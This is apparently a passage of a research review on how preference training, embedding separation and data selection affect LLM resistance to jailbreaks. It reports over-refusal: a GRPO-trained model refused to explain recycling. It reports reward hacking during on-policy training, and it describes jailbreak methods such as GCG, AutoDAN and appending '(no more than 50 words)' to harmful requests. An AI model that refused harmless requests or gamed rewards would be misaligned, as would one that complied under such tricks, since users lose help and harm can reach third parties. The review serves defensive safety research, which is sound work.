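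The best source of responses may also change during training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that which preference data a model needs depends on its stage of alignment. Some developers use on-policy data from the start, while others begin with outside responses and switch later. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* warns, citing earlier work, that overusing on-policy data can destabilize training and greatly reduce performance.

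A cleaner test of the shortcut explanation would build two datasets from the responses of two outside models, using the same prompts, judge and number of pairs. In the first, each model would write half of the chosen responses and half of the rejected ones. In the second, one model would write the chosen response in 90% of the pairs, but the judge's labels would still be correct. Both datasets would be entirely off-policy, so a higher ASR with the second would suggest that authorship acts as a shortcut. If the two ASRs were the same, unfamiliar text or wrong labels would better explain Wang and colleagues' results.

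## Do models that separate safe from harmful prompts resist jailbreaks better?

Prompt separation is the distance between a trained model's embeddings of safe prompts and its embeddings of harmful ones. It differs from the separability of a preference dataset, which describes the dataset's chosen and rejected responses before training. A model with greater prompt separation might be better at refusing harmful requests, including disguised ones.

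Among the models tested so far, those that separated safe from harmful prompts more clearly usually had lower attack success rates (ASRs). But there are clear exceptions, and it is uncertain whether the separation itself protects a model. Most of the evidence comes from models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### Preference training as an estimate of divergence

*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains prompt separation with a theory of preference training. A divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero if they are the same. According to the theory, the training loss estimates the divergence between the distribution of chosen responses, D⁺, and that of rejected responses, D⁻.

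The argument is easiest to follow for the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose that a function T gives every response a score. Whatever the scores are,

KL(D⁺‖D⁻) ≥ (average of T over D⁺) − log(average of exp(T) over D⁻).

The two sides are equal when T is the log of how many times more common a response is in D⁺ than in D⁻, so maximizing the right side over T gives the divergence. Haldar and colleagues' training method, KLDO, uses β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] as T and the negative of the right side as the loss.

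Suppose refusals make up 90% of the chosen responses to a harmful prompt and 10% of the rejected ones. With scores of 1 for refusing and −1 for complying, the right side is 1.31. The best scores, about 2.2 and −2.2, raise it to 1.76, which is the true divergence. With these best scores and a β of 1, a model that used to refuse this prompt half the time would refuse it 98.8% of the time.

Other losses estimate other divergences. Haldar and colleagues match KTO with the total variation distance and BCO, which trains the model as a classifier of good and bad responses, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. DPO has its own divergence. These measures grow at different rates as the two distributions move apart. If the shares of refusals in the example were 99% and 1%, the total variation distance would rise only from 0.80 to 0.98, while the KL divergence would rise from 1.76 to 4.50. According to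 Papernotes' *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, a third-party summary of the paper, DPO's divergence also levels off when the distributions are far apart. This could explain why DPO did worst in the paper's safety experiments.

### Why compliance-refusal data should separate prompts

The theory so far concerns responses. Haldar and colleagues connect it to prompts through compliance-refusal datasets, where the chosen response to a harmful prompt is a refusal and the rejected one complies. For safe prompts, the labels are reversed. A model can't fit this data by always refusing or always complying, so it has to distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones.

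A simplified case shows what this requires of the embeddings. Suppose that the first token settles whether a response is a refusal, and that the only options are "Sorry" and "Sure". If h is the embedding from which the model predicts this token, the model prefers to refuse when

(W_Sorry − W_Sure)·h > 0,

where W_Sorry and W_Sure are the two tokens' unembeddings. Training has to make this true for harmful prompts and false for safe ones, which puts the two groups on opposite sides of a flat boundary. It doesn't have to put them far from the boundary, because longer unembeddings would also make the model more confident.

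In ordinary preference data, both responses to a safe prompt usually comply and differ only in quality, and both responses to a harmful prompt may be refusals, so fitting the data depends less on telling safe prompts from harmful ones. According to Papernotes' summary of the theorem, an optimally trained model recovers the prompt's safety label with a probability above one half for either kind of data, and the probability is at least as high for compliance-refusal data.

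A linear probe could fail to separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones in the same dataset. As with NVIDIA's safety pairs, always preferring the refusal would be right only half the time if safe and harmful prompts were equally common. A probe could do better if the response embeddings also reflected how harmful the prompt was. So a model trained on data with low separability could still separate safe and harmful prompts widely.

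### The Bhattacharyya distance

Haldar and colleagues measure prompt separation with the Bhattacharyya distance. For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

D_B = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / [4(σ₁² + σ₂²)] + ½ log[(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2σ₁σ₂)].

The first term measures the gap between the means, and the second measures the difference in spread. If both variances are 1, the second term is zero, and means 2 apart give a distance of 0.5, while means 4 apart give 2. For embeddings with many coordinates, covariance matrices replace the variances.

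The distances in real models are larger. A later paper by Haldar, Mei and colleagues, *f-GRPO & Beyond* (2026), reports 2.48 for Qwen2.5-7B before safety training and 4.02 to 18.04 afterwards. If the two groups of prompts lay on a line with equal variances, a distance of 2.48 would put their averages about 4.5 standard deviations apart, enough to classify 98.7% of prompts correctly. The model evidently already separated most safe prompts from harmful ones before safety training. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, by Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, likewise reports a layer in pretrained models that separates safe from unsafe concepts. Safety training mostly widens an existing gap, and the gap alone is not enough to make a model refuse.

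### How strong is the link?

In the 2025 experiments, Haldar and colleagues trained five models with DPO, KTO, BCO and KLDO. They tested them on AdvBench and on SALAD, a safety benchmark that includes harmful requests rewritten with known jailbreaks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, as Papernotes gives them:

| Method | D_B | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.10 | 4.6% | 59.1% |
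| KTO | 4.25 | 1.0% | 56.9% |
| KLDO | 9.19 | 0.2% | 49.8% |
| BCO | 11.77 | 0.6% | 45.4% |

The ASR on SALAD fell with every increase in separation (D_B), but a model with more than twice DPO's separation still complied with almost half the requests. The correlation between D_B and the ASR was −0.82, so separation accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in ASR. A correlation this strong would be very unlikely if the two were unrelated (p < 0.001). However, the test treats every trained model as an independent observation, and models trained from the same base resemble each other, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

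The February 2025 version of *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* called separation a significant indicator of resilience against jailbreaks. The published version's abstract refers more generally to model safety.

Both models tested had greater separation (D_B) and robustness when trained on compliance-refusal data than on ordinary preference data. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with KLDO, had a D_B of 9.19 and a combined robustness score of 92 with compliance-refusal data, compared with 3.34 and 61 with preference data. A Llama 3.2 model had a D_B of 5.75 and a robustness score of 95 with compliance-refusal data, compared with 4.53 and 31 with preference data. Llama's robustness improved a great deal with only a small change in separation, so the data probably also helped in some other way, perhaps by giving the model more examples of refusals.

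### On-policy training

*f-GRPO & Beyond* tests the link on a larger scale. Haldar and colleagues safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B in 22 ways. Nine methods learned from a fixed compliance-refusal dataset. Seven were on-policy, using a reward model to score responses that the model generated during training. These were GRPO and six versions of f-GRPO, which estimates the divergence between responses with above-average and below-average rewards. The other six were hybrid methods that combined both kinds of training.

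The researchers used SALAD again, along with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Averaging their results for each type of training gives the following:

| Training | Models | D_B | ASR, GCG | ASR, SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 9 | 10.4 | 15% | 45% |
| Hybrid | 6 | 13.3 | 8% | 31% |
| On-policy | 7 | 5.1 | 37% | 59% |

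The on-policy models separated prompts least and were also the least robust. Across all 22 models, the correlation of D_B with ASR is −0.78 for GCG and −0.75 for SALAD. Among the 15 models that weren't trained on-policy, the correlation for SALAD is −0.84, so the pattern isn't just a difference between on-policy models and the rest.

These results don't show that on-policy training in itself reduces separation. The fixed dataset directly trained the model to refuse harmful requests and answer safe ones, while the on-policy models relied on a small reward model trained on general helpfulness and harmlessness data. Haldar and colleagues blame reward hacking for the weaker separation. With a better reward model, on-policy training might have separated the prompts just as well.

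A few individual results go against the overall pattern:

| Loss and training | D_B | ASR, GCG | ASR, SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson χ², fixed dataset | 17.33 | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Pearson χ², hybrid | 12.48 | 0.0% | 14.7% |
| Pearson χ², on-policy | 6.31 | 1.5% | 17.0% |
| Reverse KL, hybrid | 16.65 | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| Total variation, hybrid | 18.04 | 3.4% | 30.0% |

The three models trained with the χ² loss were about equally robust, although the on-policy model's separation was only slightly more than a third of that of the model trained on the fixed dataset. The model with the widest separation of all complied with six times as many SALAD requests as the reverse-KL hybrid. D_B can therefore roughly indicate which models are safer, but it is a poor way to choose between two good ones.

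Haldar and colleagues also report an average robustness score, but it should not count as evidence of a link between separation and jailbreak resistance. D_B makes up a quarter of the score, so the score rises with separation even if ASR stays the same.

### Stronger training and blanket refusals

More effective training could both increase separation and lower ASR, even if separation itself has no effect on refusals. A loss that changes the model more may make it refuse more often and also move its embeddings of safe and harmful prompts further apart. KTO and one of the other losses both estimate the total variation distance in Haldar and colleagues' theory, and both used the fixed dataset. The KTO model had a D_B of 5.99 and an ASR of 68% on SALAD, while the other had 13.46 and 39%. Something besides the choice of divergence, such as how much each loss changed the model, must explain that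 difference.

DPO's poor results fit this explanation. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyze DPO's gradient and conclude that DPO is poorly suited to teaching refusals. If so, DPO would produce models with little separation and high ASR, even if neither caused the other. A fairer test would compare models that had moved equally far from the reference model, or measure D_B and ASR repeatedly during a single training run.

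Blanket refusal would weaken the link between separation and ASR, because a model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero without separating safe prompts from harmful ones. In Haldar and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO refused to explain how recycling could reduce a carbon footprint. Excessive refusal might also explain why the on-policy χ² model had a low ASR despite its low separation. That model scored 44% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 55% for the other two χ² models. But this is only weak evidence, because every on-policy model had a fairly low IFEval score, including those that complied with most attacks. A direct check would measure how often each model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

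### The Alignment Quality Index

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, turn the separation of safe and unsafe text into a score for the model. Their Alignment Quality Index (AQI) starts with an embedding that combines a model's layers, then applies two older measures of how well data form clusters. The Xie-Beni index (XBI) compares spread with distance:

XBI = S / D²,

where D is the distance between the averages of the two groups and S is the mean squared distance of each embedding from its own group's average. A low value means compact groups that are far apart. The Calinski-Harabasz index (CHI) divides the variation between the groups by the variation within them, and adjusts for the number of embeddings, n. The AQI is

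AQI = λ/XBI + (1 − λ)·CHI,

with λ normally set to 0.5. A higher score is meant to indicate a better-aligned model.

Borah and colleagues combine the two indices because they consider XBI a measure of local compactness and CHI a measure of global separation. But with two groups of equal size, the variation between the groups is nD²/4 and the variation within them is nS, so

CHI = (n − 2)·D²/(4S) = [(n − 2)/4]·(1/XBI).

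The indices then contain the same information. With 1,000 embeddings, CHI is about 250 times as large as 1/XBI, so it almost entirely determines the AQI. The raw score also grows with the number of texts, which makes scores from samples of different sizes hard to compare.

To validate the AQI, Borah and colleagues used three versions of Llama-2-7B and tested one of them a second time with adversarial prompts. The AQI ranked these four cases in the same order as two scores based on judgments of the models' outputs. Two random rankings of four items agree about 4% of the time, so the match is modest evidence. The comparison also didn't use ASR.

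In three further tests, the AQI and the output scores gave different results, which Borah and colleagues take as a sign that the AQI detects hidden problems. After further training on ordinary conversations, for example, a model's AQI fell from 0.85 to 0.68 while one output score barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. The drop could be an early warning or a false alarm, and only later attacks on the model could show which. In another test, a higher sampling temperature, which makes responses more random, halved that output score but hardly affected the AQI. Borah and colleagues count this stability as an advantage, but if the responses really became worse, the AQI did not reflect it.

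### Safe and harmful prompts also differ in topic

A model could score well on a measure like the AQI by separating prompts by topic or wording, without representing harm at all. The AQI's safe prompts come from MMLU, a test of academic and general knowledge, and include "What's the official language of Suriname?" Its unsafe prompts ask for things like phishing scripts and racist jokes. Borah and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can produce spurious clusters. They also combine the model's layers using weights trained to push safe and unsafe text apart, which makes wide separation more likely.

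*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) found that embeddings generally separate by subject area, so a clear gap between two sets of prompts may only reflect a difference in topic. A more convincing test would match the topics, for example by comparing a question about recognising a phishing email with a request to write one.

Comparing models on one fixed set of prompts keeps the difference in topic constant, so the correlations in Haldar and colleagues' experiments can't come from topic alone. But a model could still get a higher D_B by representing topics more distinctly, which would help little when a safe and a harmful prompt are about the same topic.

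### What a jailbreak does to the embedding

Most measures of prompt separation use undisguised harmful prompts, but a jailbreak may change a prompt's embedding. Suppose embeddings lie on a line, with safe prompts normally distributed around 0 and harmful prompts around D, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model refuses any prompt beyond the midpoint, D/2. If a jailbreak moves harmful prompts a distance s towards the safe ones, the model still refuses them with probability Φ(D/2 − s).

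| Distance D | D_B | Refused if s = 3 | Refused if s = three-quarters of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 8 | 8 | 84% | 2% |

If a jailbreak moves every prompt by the same distance, a wider gap between safe and harmful prompts makes the model much safer. If it instead moves each prompt a fixed fraction of the way to the safe group, a wider gap doesn't help, and in this example it makes the model less safe.

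The effect seems to depend on the kind of attack. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) examines prompts with a separate embedding model, not with the language model under attack. When an attack adds a string of characters to a harmful request, the embedding still mostly reflects the request, but presenting the request as harmless moves the embedding to a region between the safe and harmful prompts. Prompt separation may therefore predict resistance to added strings better than resistance to role-play or innocent-sounding excuses.

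In *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment*, Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025) measure this problem by adding a group of jailbreaks to the safe and unsafe groups. In a model trained with DPO, the average unsafe embedding was 5.16 from the average safe embedding, while the average jailbreak embedding was 0.57 from it. A measure that used plain harmful text and left out jailbreaks would have rated this model as well separated.

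Their Adversarial Vulnerability Quality Index (AVQI) gives such a model a worse score. For two groups, let R be the distance between their averages divided by the sum of their average spreads. Let DI, the Dunn index, be the smallest distance between any two group averages divided by the diameter of the widest group. Then

AVQI = ½[1/R(safe, unsafe) + 1/R(safe, jailbreak)] + 1/DI.

A higher score means a more vulnerable model. Khanna and colleagues rescale the scores to give the best model they tested 0 and the worst 100, so adding a model can change the others' scores.

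They ranked 21 models, with Vicuna-1.5, GPT-3.5 and a Mixtral model as the most vulnerable and GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B among the least. The ranking broadly agrees with their attack results, but models with more safety training would probably do better on almost any such measure. Computing the index also requires a model's internal activations, which OpenAI doesn't release for its GPT models, so the scores for those models must be based on some substitute.

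The published values of R also appear to be inverted. R is defined as distance divided by spread, so it should be larger for groups that are further apart. But it is 0.31 for safe and unsafe text and 2.51 for safe text and jailbreaks, which are closer together. These values fit spread divided by distance. If they went into the formula unchanged, better separation would make a model look more vulnerable.

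The three groups also come from different sources. The safe text is from MMLU, the unsafe text is from a collection of toxic web text, and the jailbreaks are from Khanna and colleagues' benchmark. Jailbreaks may lie close to the MMLU questions partly because both are written as instructions or questions. Comparing each harmful request with a disguised version of the same request would avoid this problem.

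A model may comply with a jailbreak even when its embeddings distinguish the prompt from safe ones. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* trained a small classifier on the final layer and used it to block prompts. The classifier greatly increased refusals of malicious requests that had got past the model's own safety training, so the embeddings of those requests evidently differed from those of safe prompts.

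Jennifer Xu's *Refusal and Harmful Compliance in LLMs* compares harmful requests that a model refuses with those it accepts. Xu attacked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with learned strings of characters and averaged the embeddings of the first eight tokens of each response. The signal-to-noise ratio between the two groups peaked at 0.275 in layer 9, so the groups overlapped heavily even after the model had begun to respond.

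### Does widening the gap make a model safer?

Deliberately changing the separation tests cause and effect better than comparing finished models does. Zhao, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Enhancing Safety of Large Language Models via Embedding Space Separation*, fine-tune models to increase the distance between harmful and safe representations. Their method, ES2, also penalises changes in output on harmless prompts, so that the model stays useful. They report that ES2 improves safety.

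Zhao and colleagues designed ES2 partly in response to attacks that alter a harmful prompt's embedding to push it towards the safe region. Widening the gap between safe and harmful prompts is a natural defence. If the boundary is halfway between the two groups, doubling the distance between them doubles how far an attacker has to push a typical harmful prompt. An attacker who can only change the prompt's text may not face the same increase in difficulty, because the training may also change how far a rewording moves the embedding.

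The result supports a causal link but doesn't prove one. Fine-tuning with a distance term changes many weights, and the model may become safer for reasons unrelated to distance. For example, training could push harmful prompts so far from anything familiar that the model responds with nonsense, which a judge would count as harmless. A useful control would apply the same amount of training to push apart two groups of prompts that don't differ in safety. If ASR fell just as much, the separation between safe and harmful prompts would not be the cause.

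Khanna and colleagues tried a similar approach with GRACE, which combines preference training with terms that move safe responses away from unsafe responses and jailbreaks. They report that it reduced ASR by 35% to 39%. Ordinary DPO on pairs of safe and adversarial responses lowered it only from 67.4% to 63.8% for Llama-3 8B. With GRACE, the distance between safe text and jailbreaks rose from 0.57 to 5.31. However, the base model stays frozen while GRACE learns to weight its layers, so part of that increase may come from measuring a different mix of layers.

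*Q-realign* (2026) found that further fine-tuning of safety-trained models made their activations for benign and malicious prompts harder to separate and sharply increased harmful outputs. We would expect this if poorer separation made models less safe, but fine-tuning could also have caused both changes independently. Separating prompts well may not protect models against fine-tuning attacks, since Im and Li found that training on reversed labels undoes learned preferences faster in models that do so.

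## Does choosing data by its geometry make the trained model more robust?

Most of the evidence on separability comes from comparing datasets that also had different authors and labels. Selecting pairs and retraining the model avoids much of this problem. Researchers choose a subset from one pool of pairs by some measurement, then train one copy of a model on it and a fresh copy on a random subset of the same size from that pool. If the first copy resists attacks better by more than chance, the choice of pairs must be the reason.

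Even then, the measurement itself may not be the cause. A rule that favours large embedding differences might take most of its pairs from one source dataset, which would also change the training data's topics, writers and share of jailbreaks.

Chance is another difficulty, because models trained in the same way can have different weaknesses. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how similar two models are in which prompts break them. Models from one pretraining run with different safety data were less similar than models from separate runs with the same safety data, by 0.256 on a correlation scale. Almost all of that gap came from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. On jailbreaks written by people, the models from one run were slightly more similar. Safety data can therefore change a model's weaknesses a lot, but the effect may depend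 on the kind of jailbreak.

Few data-selection experiments have tested the trained model against jailbreaks. Margin-based selection has mostly been used to improve helpfulness. The test of CHES filtering used plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, and it did not include a random subset for comparison.

### How DOG-DPO chooses pairs

*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) did run such a comparison with jailbreaks. It pooled 259,000 pairs from five safety datasets. The largest is CValues-English, with about 131,000 pairs, followed by PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The two smallest are Egida, with 6,410 pairs built around jailbreaks, and Safer-Instruct, with 5,721 pairs about hate speech and self-harm.

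The method first computes the difference vector of every pair, using embeddings from the model to be trained. For each dataset, it finds the 50 directions in which the difference vectors vary most. It uses the CValues directions as a shared basis, removes the part of every other dataset's directions that lies within that basis, and keeps the rest as residual directions. For example, if the shared basis were (1, 0, 0) and another dataset had the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the residual direction would be (0, 1, 0).

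The method then projects each difference vector onto the shared directions and its own dataset's residual directions, and squares the results. It reduces the residual values of pairs that are unusual for their dataset, since these may be noise. This gives each pair a feature vector φ, whose length q is the pair's magnitude.

Some of the directions have a recognisable meaning. In the pairs with the largest projections onto one shared direction, one response refuses to help with fraud and the other helps. Other directions capture the same contrast for violent crime and manipulation. Egida's leading residual direction picks out jailbreaks that hide a request inside Python code.

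The aim is to select pairs with large magnitudes that don't duplicate each other. The similarity of pairs i and j is

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A matrix L combines similarity with magnitude through Lᵢⱼ = qᵢqⱼKᵢⱼ, and the method looks for a subset with a large value of log det(L + εI), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite.

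Suppose that two pairs have feature vectors of length 2. For two pairs, the determinant of L is

qᵢ²qⱼ²(1 − Kᵢⱼ²) = 16(1 − Kᵢⱼ²).

If the vectors are parallel, both (2, 0), then K is 1 and the determinant is 0. If they are perpendicular, (2, 0) and (0, 2), and σ is 2, then K is 0.37 and the determinant is 13.8. A method that only adds magnitudes would score both subsets 4.

Checking every possible subset of 30,000 pairs is impossible, so the method adds one pair at a time. At each step, it takes the pair with the highest value of

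θq + (1 − θ) × (increase in log det),

where θ, normally 0.1, gives extra weight to magnitude. After choosing (2, 0), adding (0, 2) would raise the log determinant from 1.39 to 2.63. Adding a second (2, 0) would make it strongly negative.

These formulas can miss swapped labels, which matters for safety. Swapping a pair's labels reverses its difference vector but leaves the squared projections unchanged. CValues pairs have no residual directions, so for half of the pool the method can't distinguish a pair that rewards refusing from one that rewards complying. It relies on the source datasets' labels being mostly correct.

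### How well the selected pairs worked

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models on 30,000 selected pairs, or 11.6% of the pool. They measured robustness as 1 minus the average attack success rate (ASR) on four benchmarks. One of these uses AutoDAN, an attack that evolves jailbreak prompts through repeated small changes.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.746 | 0.616 |
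| Random 30,000 | 0.811 | 0.692 |
| 30,000 chosen by clustering | 0.898 | 0.749 |
| 30,000 chosen with a reward model | 0.960 | 0.717 |
| DOG-DPO without the determinant | 0.961 | 0.769 |
| DOG-DPO | 0.966 | 0.773 |
| All 259,000 | 0.977 | 0.744 |

DOG-DPO cut Llama's average ASR to about 3%, compared with 19% for random pairs and 2% for the full pool. Gemma stayed much more vulnerable, with an average ASR of 23% after DOG-DPO, 31% after training on random pairs and 26% after training on the full pool.

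Zhang and colleagues used one random seed, so the small gaps in the table are weak evidence. Replacing CValues with another dataset as the source of the shared basis changed ASR by up to 1.5 percentage points on individual tests, which gives a rough idea of the variation to expect. The advantage over random selection is far larger than this variation. The advantage over the version without the determinant is half a point or less, although it was nearly 5 points for Llama with a budget of 10,000 pairs, where duplicates take up a larger share of the budget.

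Simple clustering, which doesn't use the shared and residual directions, achieved more than half of DOG-DPO's gain over random selection in both models. Variety in the embeddings therefore seems useful even without those directions. Selecting data with a reward model worked almost as well as DOG-DPO for Llama, but only slightly better than random selection for Gemma.

Careful selection made less difference in a larger model. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, and its AutoDAN ASR fell from 81.7% to 6.5% with random pairs and 0.2% with DOG-DPO. Random pairs therefore achieved over nine-tenths of DOG-DPO's reduction. On WildJailbreak, ASR fell from 51% to 7% with random pairs and 3.5% with DOG-DPO, a difference of only 7 prompts out of 200.

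Selecting data by a bad rule can also leave a model less robust than using no rule. DEITA, which uses a language model to score examples for quality and complexity, left the 8-billion-parameter model with an AutoDAN attack success rate of 24.4%.

The geometric calculations are quick. For Llama-3.2-3B, computing the difference vectors took 24 minutes and selecting the pairs took 15 seconds. Training on the subset took another 90 minutes, compared with about 13 hours for the full pool.

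### Large embedding differences are not large reward margins

Zhang and colleagues varied θ to see how much magnitude should count. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 left the ASR on WildJailbreak unchanged and lowered it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Higher values made the model less safe. At θ = 1, which selects pairs by magnitude alone, the ASR rose from 10.5% to 25.5% on WildJailbreak and from 2.9% to 21.4% under AutoDAN.

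Preferring pairs with larger embedding differences is therefore not a safe way to choose data. But the experiment doesn't show that such pairs are harmful, because every setting favoured large differences to some extent. Even at θ = 0, magnitude counts because q is part of the matrix L. Setting θ = 1 removed the penalty for choosing similar pairs.

The mix of source datasets may also have changed. The version of DOG-DPO without the determinant also ranks pairs by the size of their projections, but it first rescales the scores within each dataset and keeps the scores for shared and residual directions separate. Its AutoDAN ASR was only 3.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. If the sweep used the same model, as its similar figures suggest, much of the damage at θ = 1 may have come from pairs in datasets whose embeddings differ more displacing pairs from the others.

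As another explanation, Zhang and colleagues suggest that selecting by magnitude picks "easy" pairs with large margins, which contribute little to the gradient. They didn't test this, and magnitude is a poor substitute for a reward margin, which depends only on the part of the difference along the reward model's weight vector w. If w is (0, 1), a difference of (6, 0) has a margin of 0, while a shorter one of (1, 2) has a margin of 2. The explanation also can't apply at the start of training, when every pair has the same weight in the gradient.

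If anything, the good result for selection with a reward model is a reason to doubt that large reward margins make models easier to attack. A direct test would compare two subsets from the same mix of datasets that have equally varied features, one with large reward margins and the other with small ones.

### Tracing a harmful behaviour to individual pairs

DOG-DPO selects pairs that together cover many directions, while Goodfire's probe-based data attribution finds and removes pairs that point in one harmful direction.

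The harmful behaviour arose by accident during the training of OLMo 2 7B. Before DPO, the model refused a request to spread false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied in 95% of attempts when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". Other instructions about format or tone had a similar effect, and the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

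To trace the behaviour, Goodfire found 150 prompts that made the model comply only after DPO and only with the added instruction. For each prompt, the researchers fed the compliant response and the earlier refusal into the pre-DPO model, and subtracted the refusal's embedding from the compliant response's. They averaged these differences to get the probe. Adding the probe to the pre-DPO model's activations made it comply too, but again only when the prompt included a formatting instruction, so the probe captured something close to the behaviour.

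The researchers then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by the cosine similarity between each pair's difference vector and the probe. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the difference vector but keeps its sign. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the refusal was chosen and the compliant response was rejected.

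Finally, the researchers changed the data and reran DPO from the start. They tested the models on 120 new prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses | Effect on a maths test |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | No noticeable drop |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% | Small drop |
| Remove all pairs involving four source models | 84% | No significant drop |

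Label swapping is the most informative of these changes. It left the texts and the distance between the two embeddings in each pair unchanged, yet harmful responses fell by more than three-quarters, so distance can't explain the drop. The model's safety depended on the direction of the difference between the embeddings and on which response was labeled as preferred.

The source-model result is less precise. Twenty models wrote the responses, and Goodfire dropped every pair containing a response from any of the four ranked worst. It ranked the models using a variant of the probe that compares each pair with each of the 150 differences and keeps the highest similarity. Other ranking methods picked different sets of four. If the twenty models contributed equally, this step removed about 37% of the dataset, compared with 8% for the 30,000 pairs, so some of the larger reduction may come from removing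 more data.

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the probe worked better than removing the same number chosen at random, by a language-model judge or by a gradient-based estimate of each pair's influence. With the smallest number of removals, the judge and the gradient method did better than the probe. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge, not counting the work of building the probe.

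This method can't predict the result of a first training run, because building the probe requires responses from a model that has already learned the behaviour. It also targets one narrow weakness, so a model that stops complying with requests for short harmful messages may still be vulnerable to role-play or AutoDAN attacks.

### Filtering doesn't work for every behaviour

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried similar methods on seven behaviours that a smaller version of OLMo 3 picked up in supervised fine-tuning. They removed the 10% or 25% of training examples that each method rated most responsible for a behaviour, then retrained the model. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Removing 10% of the data didn't make the model use phrases like "your feelings are valid" any less, even though only about 0.2%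 of the examples contained such a phrase.

Refusal was the main exception. Filtering reduced it, and putting the removed examples back restored it. Training only on coding problems produced most of the other behaviours, but not refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect the model already had many typical assistant habits, which almost any chat data could bring out, but had to learn refusal from particular examples. If so, refusal is a better target for data selection than most behaviours. Their experiments used supervised fine-tuning on a small sample, so the pattern may differ for DPO.

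Filtering is also limited because it can only remove what a model would learn from the data. Bhalla and colleagues compared it with reward shaping, which adds a multiple of a feature's score to the reward, or subtracts it, during training. A developer can increase the multiple until the correction outweighs the original data. In four models that DPO had made less safe, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without making the models refuse more harmless ones.

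Earlier training can also undo the effect of filtering. When Bhalla and colleagues filtered out preference pairs that rewarded questionable fan fiction, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. The supervised data contained a much larger group of similar examples, and the remaining preference pairs may have strengthened what the model had learned from those examples.

### Coverage of topics and attack styles

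A simpler explanation for DOG-DPO's success is that varied difference vectors come from varied prompts. Its directions partly correspond to kinds of harm and kinds of jailbreak, so the method may mainly ensure that the training data covers many of both.

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues tested variety directly in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025). They made Egida, one of the five datasets in the DOG-DPO pool, by combining 2,949 harmful requests with a range of jailbreak templates. For training, they used six broad topics and kept only prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from the model. They paired that response, as the rejected one, with a safe response from Mistral 7B or Phi-3 as the chosen one. They tested on three other topics and different attack styles.

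Four already safety-trained Llama and Qwen models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, became more robust to these unfamiliar attacks. The attack success rate fell by 10% to 30%. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which kept improving steadily.

The chosen and rejected responses in these pairs should be very easy to tell apart, because the chosen one always comes from another model and is safe, while the rejected one always comes from the model being trained and is unsafe. Wang and colleagues got their least safe models from data that also took chosen responses from another model and rejected ones from the model being trained. The results probably differ because a classifier had checked the labels in Egida, so every pair actually contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one. High separability evidently doesn't prevent a model from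 learning to resist new jailbreaks.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues then varied the number of topics from 1 to 6 and the number of attack styles from 1 to 12. More variety helped in some cases, but not significantly. The number of pairs mattered more. The choice of model also had a large effect. After training on 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

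Other studies disagree about whether more varied training data makes models safer. *TRIDENT* (2025) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful instructions, disguised with either one jailbreak tactic or many. The copy trained on many tactics was the safest. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) found that adding more types of jailbreak to the training data improved resistance to two unfamiliar attacks, but the more varied dataset was also larger. In *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025), however, more varied safety data didn't consistently make models safer, and general abilities tended to decline as the amount of safety data grew. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports equally mixed results for classifiers that detect unsafe behaviour.

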